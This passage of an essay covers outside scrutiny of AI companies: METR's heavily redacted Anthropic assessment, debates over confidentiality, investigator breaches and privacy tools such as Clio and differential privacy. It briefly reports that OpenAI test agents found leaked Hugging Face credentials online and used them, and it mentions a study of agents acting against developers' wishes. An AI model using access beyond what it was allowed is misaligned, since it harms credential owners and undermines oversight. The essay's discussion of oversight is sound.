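Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The work drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included benchmark scores and training metrics rather than a collection of session transcripts, so the two cases are comparable only in their terms.

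METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusion. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

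The access was still valuable. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version of the same document, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would not have learned how close the estimate was to two.

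The subject probably explains the heavier redaction better than any general difference between the two companies, since details of how to do AI research faster are worth more to a competitor than an account of one agent's misconduct. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

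### Confidentiality against independent checking

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for restricting publication because some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore prefers to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

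Investigators can also suffer breaches. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either incident, but it treated both as near misses. An investigator who takes transcripts away creates the same kind of risk that Cursor took when it shared traces with Fireworks. Reading the transcripts on the company's premises avoids most of that risk.

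The opposing argument is that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI system as safe, whereas a financial auditor can check accounts against settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop if they rest on judgements that others can't examine. Researchers need to see the evidence to find out which methods work. Publishing only a verdict also hides disagreement, since another expert might read the same ambiguous transcript differently.

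Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A less drastic option would be to give a second team the same access and let it publish any disagreement. The company could also agree to release redacted passages after a year or two, when many commercial secrets will have lost their value. Both measures would make the first team's conclusions easier to trust without requiring the company to publish raw transcripts.

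### Test runs and customers' sessions

OpenAI could share the Hugging Face transcripts fairly easily because they came from its own tests, which involved no customer prompts or code. But even test runs can contain other people's secrets. These agents had found working Hugging Face credentials online and used them. Wijk and colleagues also omitted from their report the names of some outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident.

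If the incident had involved customers' sessions, OpenAI would have needed to check its contracts, and data protection law would have applied to any personal data in the text. Some transcripts might not have existed, because the customers had zero data retention. A provider can prepare by including a contract term that lets outside investigators examine sessions after a serious incident, on the provider's premises and under a duty of confidentiality. The investigators could start with event logs, as parties to a lawsuit can, and open full transcripts only where necessary. They should choose the sample themselves, because OpenAI's first selection contained less than a third of the relevant activity.

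### Analysing many sessions without reading them

Companies also want to know how people use their agents in general, which doesn't require anyone to read a particular session. Anthropic described an early tool for this purpose, Clio, in December 2024. It works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and groups those that are similar.
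3. A model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

An analyst using Clio might learn, without seeing anyone's database, that many people ask for help with failed database imports. Anthropic first applied Clio to a million conversations with its Claude chatbot. In 2025 it used Clio for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use AI at work. One of these studies covered 500,000 coding interactions, including sessions in Claude Code.

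Clio's safeguards reduce the risk of exposing someone but don't put a mathematical limit on it. A model may leave a revealing detail in a description, and someone with many accounts could submit near-copies of another person's conversation to push a small group over the minimum size. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a successor called Urania that uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that including any one record can multiply the probability of a given result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5%.

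This guarantee weakens when the same secret appears in many records. If each session counts as one record and a firm's unusual project appears in 100 sessions, the combined limit is e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. For agent sessions, the guarantee should therefore cover everything from one user, or preferably one organisation.

Aggregate analysis can also create new copies of session data. The summaries, embeddings and sample conversations used to describe each group may remain in storage after the provider has deleted the original sessions. Researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from some embeddings. If another company runs the analysis, it receives the sessions too, as Fireworks did when it classified chats for Notion's usage reports. Each of these copies needs its own access rules and a deletion date no later than that of the original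 sessions.

The privacy safeguards also make such tools unsuitable for investigating a rare incident. If one of the payroll company's 130,000 sessions a year sent salary records to a stranger, a tool that drops small groups would probably leave that session out of the results. The company could instead run a targeted search that flags individual sessions, as the investigators at OpenAI did, and have a few authorised people read the flagged passages.
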